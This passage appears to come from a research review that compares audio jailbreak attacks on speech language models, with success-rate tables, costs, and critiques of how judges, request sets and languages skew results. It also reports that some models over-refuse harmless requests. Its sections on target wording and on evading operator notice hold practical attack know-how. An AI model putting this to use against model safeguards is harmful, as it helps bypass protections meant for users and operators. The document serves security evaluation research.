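Fang and colleagues retested AdvWave on three models in May 2026, alongside TAGO and SpeechGuard, an earlier attack that adds noise to the whole recording. They used two synthetic voices for each of 50 requests. The table gives success rates by judge model, with refusal-phrase rates in parentheses.

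| Model | Plain request | SpeechGuard | AdvWave | TAGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 0% (0%) | 42% (100%) | 45% (70%) | 86% (99%) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1% (19%) | 49% (94%) | 4% (36%) | 53% (97%) |
| LLaMA-Omni | 49% (95%) | 34% (100%) | 68% (100%) | 72% (100%) |

On LLaMA-Omni, SpeechGuard raised the refusal-phrase rate to 100 percent but lowered the judged rate below that of plain requests. TAGO's four-point lead over AdvWave on the same model could easily be due to chance.

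None of the three models appears to convert its audio input into discrete tokens. Fang and colleagues use "audio tokens" to mean the continuous vectors that an encoder computes from a spectrogram. They describe no codebook or cluster assignment, and TAGO sends ordinary gradients from the answer to the waveform without approximating the gradient of any discrete step. At each iteration, TAGO updates only the parts of the recording with the strongest gradients, which covered a quarter of the vectors' positions in the results above.

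The retest therefore doesn't involve a token search. AdvWave becomes a single-stage attack that optimizes a suffix, as Kang and colleagues recommend for models without a tokenizer. Its success rates of 4 percent on Qwen2.5-Omni and 68 percent on LLaMA-Omni are not evidence for or against the two-stage method.

The retest may also understate what AdvWave can do. Fang and colleagues attribute its low scores on the Qwen models to stronger safety training, but they also limited it to 500 iterations, while the original work allowed up to 3,000. TAGO had the same limit, but it can change the whole recording, while AdvWave can change only the suffix. Knowing how many AdvWave runs reached the limit would help show whether it mattered.

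Comparisons of success rates also need to account for the wording of the target response. Fang and colleagues ran TAGO on every model with the target opening "Sure, here is", and then with one in each model's own style. The tailored openings raised the judged success rate from 71 to 86 percent on Qwen3-Omni, from 26 to 53 percent on Qwen2.5-Omni and from 48 to 72 percent on LLaMA-Omni.

In the Qwen2.5-Omni result, the tailored opening, "Well, first you need to", matches the model's usual phrasing without mentioning the task. Matching that phrasing can evidently double an attack's success by itself. AdvWave's comparison of targets couldn't separate this effect from the effect of naming the task.

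Success rates also depend on the set of requests. Qwen2.5-Omni complied with 1 percent of plain requests from AdvBench and 18.5 percent of those from HarmBench, another standard set. An attack's success rate should always appear with the plain-request rate for the same set, since only the difference can be due to the attack.

### Cost and access

Feng and colleagues tested attacks on ten open models, using a common set of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Their taxonomy includes the greedy token search, but they excluded it from the test, along with all other attacks that need access to a model's internals. SpeechGPT is not one of the ten models.

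Their strongest attack, Acoustic Best-of-N, tries each request spoken in 20 ways and counts a success if any of them works. Its success rate was 0.458, compared with 0.071 for a plain spoken request. Rewriting the request as a role-play, which they call narrative framing, reached 0.376 with a single recording.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Cost per request | Success rate | Models tested |
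|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy token search | Feed in tokens and read the loss | 363 iterations on average | 0.89 | SpeechGPT |
| AdvWave | Weights | Up to 3,000 epochs | 0.60 | SpeechGPT |
| Narrative framing | Send audio | 12 seconds | 0.376 | Ten others |
| Acoustic Best-of-N | Send audio | 75 seconds | 0.458 | Ten others |

The rates in this table come from different models, requests and judges, so only the last two are comparable, and even those differ in the number of tries. Twenty independent tries with a 3 percent chance each would succeed at least once 46 percent of the time. An attacker could try about six role-plays in the 75 seconds that Acoustic Best-of-N takes. Those six tries would need to raise the rate by only eight points to match Acoustic Best-of-N's rate.

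Counting the best of 20 tries also means the judge can wrongly pass a failed answer on any of the 20. If it did so for 1 percent of failed answers, independently each time, it would record a success on 18 percent of requests where every try had failed. The agreement between judge and students applies to single answers, so it doesn't rule out this buildup of errors over 20 tries.

The 0.458 can't be attributed to speaking style alone, because the 20 versions vary in language as well as accent, emotion, age, gender and speed. By Feng and colleagues' count, only 283 of the 2,000 recordings are in English, and the rest use translated text. A model may refuse a request in English and answer it in Korean regardless of the voice.

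Language could also explain why a guard model did little against Acoustic Best-of-N. The guard cut the success rate of text jailbreaks read aloud from 0.176 to 0.004, but that of Acoustic Best-of-N only from 0.458 to 0.441. Feng and colleagues conclude that the guard is weak against acoustic variation, but it may instead work less well outside English. A defensive system prompt lowered the success rate of Acoustic Best-of-N to 0.098, but the models then refused many more harmless requests.

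Attack success ranged from 0.12 on MOSS-Audio-4B to 0.66 on Voxtral-Small. The low figure is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because MOSS-Audio-4B also refused 56 percent of harmless requests, compared with 1 percent for Voxtral-Small.

The times in the table include preparing the audio, querying the model and judging the answers. For Acoustic Best-of-N, synthesizing speech takes 43 of the 75 seconds. Neither two-stage paper reports times, so those attacks can't be compared with the others on time. In a two-stage attack, the attacker does almost all of the work in advance on a private copy of the model. If a public service runs the same model and accepts audio files, the attacker can then send it a single recording. An attacker using Acoustic Best-of-N needs no copy, but may have to send the service 20 versions of the same harmful request, which gives its operator more chances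 to notice.
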